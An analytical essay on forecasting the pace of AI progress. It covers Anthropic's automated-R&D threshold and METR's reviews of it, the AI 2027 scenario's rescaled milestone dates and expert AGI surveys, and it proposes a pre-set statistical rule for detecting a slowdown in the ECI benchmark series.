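In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who didn't work on its Anthropic report, estimates that labour would have to become about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress through software alone. The estimate is very uncertain. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour would have to become four to nine times as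 productive. Her estimate is higher because the easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace.

Cotra describes two conditions for the threshold in the July version of the policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic's share prospectus said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic has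 promised an analysis that will cover where it stands on the threshold, according to the statement in ETV Bharat.

Part of the disagreement arises because the conditions Cotra describes don't specify how likely it must be that the threshold has been passed. METR's best guess for the speedup was about 2, so the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly even. The baseline matters too, because METR measured the speedup against a period when, as Infobae relays, Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 20% higher than METR's baseline, its benchmark estimate of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

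Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. Without enough security, someone could steal a dangerous model, which would be much worse than spending money on security that proved unnecessary. By the earlier formula, Anthropic should therefore act well before it is 50% sure.

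The evidence behind such a judgment can also be weak. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected to a staff survey's framing and small size, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. It recommended that Anthropic publish measurements that would give earlier warning.

### Scenarios and expert medians

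The AI Futures Project estimates how fast events are moving relative to its AI 2027 scenario, then rescales the scenario's remaining dates. In August it put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Its "automated coder" milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. AI would reach that milestone in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

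This method can show that progress is slower than predicted, but not necessarily that it is slowing. AI 2027 describes accelerating progress, so a steady trend would look slower and slower by comparison. The choice of predictions also affects the result. In August the forecasters dropped some older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and revised their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began. They disclosed both changes, but a fixed list of predictions would make it easier to compare results from year to year.

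They have also changed how they forecast the milestone. They used to extrapolate METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, so they now give most weight to coding uplift. They assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a regular interval. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Anyone who can measure uplift can check whether it reaches 3 by early 2027 and about 5 by mid-2027, as it should under these assumptions.

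Replying to a reader's question, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters also said in advance how a slow 2026 would affect the team's confidence. The team would probably become slightly more certain of its timelines if they seemed shorter or unchanged after a year, but might become less certain if they seemed longer, because the possible dates would spread over more years. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the case of longer timelines hasn't yet come up.

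The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. In spring 2026, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. These medians record beliefs and aren't tied to any observation. If they moved ten years later in the next survey, the panel would have become more doubtful, but it might only be reacting to the same chart as everyone else. The dates are also too distant to check soon.

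None of these markers was written to detect a slowdown.

### A rule for a slowdown

A forecaster who wants to know when to give up on the present trend needs a rule she can't reinterpret later. The example here is still an ECI that gains 15 points a year.

| What to fix | Draft setting |
|---|---|
| Series | The highest ECI score so far, with old and new models scored in the same edition of the index |
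| Old line | 15 points a year from a published starting level |
| Window | 12 months, with a second check at 15 months |
| Shortfall | At least 5 points at both checks |
| Developers | At least three leading companies have released a flagship model in the window |
| Unreleased models | They count if an outside evaluator confirms the score, from the date when training finished |
| Pauses | Confirmed pauses postpone the checks by up to three months in total |
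| Ceilings | No verdict if the newest models are near the maximum on most of the benchmarks that determine their scores |

A threshold of 7.5 points, the shortfall a halving would produce in a year, would miss half of all real halvings, because noise would push the reading above or below that level equally often. With a threshold of 5 points and a constant error of 2.5, the first check detects 84% of halvings and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. If errors grow as in a random walk, it detects 76% and gives a false alarm 8% of the time. The data-centre company could choose a lower threshold and the government office a higher one.

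The second check guards against false alarms like the one that could have followed GPT-4's release in March 2023. The ECI record rose by 7.2 points in the year before the release but only 0.8 points in the year after, which left it 6.4 points below a line continued at the earlier rate. A single check at that point would have indicated a slowdown just before the fastest acceleration in the series. By June 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro had cut the shortfall to 2.5 points, so the second check would not have confirmed the slowdown. The shortfall was partly due to starting the line at GPT-4, which was probably well above the trend. A line fitted to many models is a better starting point than the latest record.

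The participation requirement covers a period in which the leading company releases nothing and the others are still catching up. It doesn't require a slowdown at each company, because when the record is 5 points below the trend line, no company's model is above that level.

Deliberate delays are harder to handle. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. At 15 points a year, a four-month delay in the leading model accounts for a 5-point shortfall, enough to meet the threshold without any technical slowdown. The same article says that nobody outside Anthropic could check its later announcement that it had postponed a training run, because the original date was never public. If a company's word were enough, its supporters could explain away any shortfall as restraint, so the draft requires outside confirmation of a delay. It also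 limits the total allowance for delays to three months. A longer pause may be weak evidence of what is technically possible, but it still matters to someone planning for the AI systems that will exist in 2028.

The ceiling condition can leave the forecaster without an answer for a long time, so she needs to name a replacement set of tasks in advance. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 are one candidate, provided that METR also tests enough older models on them to establish the earlier trend. A reading of "at least 16 hours" should count as missing data, not as 16 hours. If the rule uses time horizons, it should also express the shortfall in units of difficulty, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length can be very unequal steps in difficulty for AI.

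A single series will miss some slowdowns. For example, a rule based on the ECI wouldn't detect the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal research tasks. A forecaster who adds a second series has to decide beforehand how to combine the two. If either can trigger the alarm, two independent series with false-alarm rates of 2% each give a combined rate of about 4%. If both must trigger it, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of detecting a halving in both falls from 84% to about 71%.
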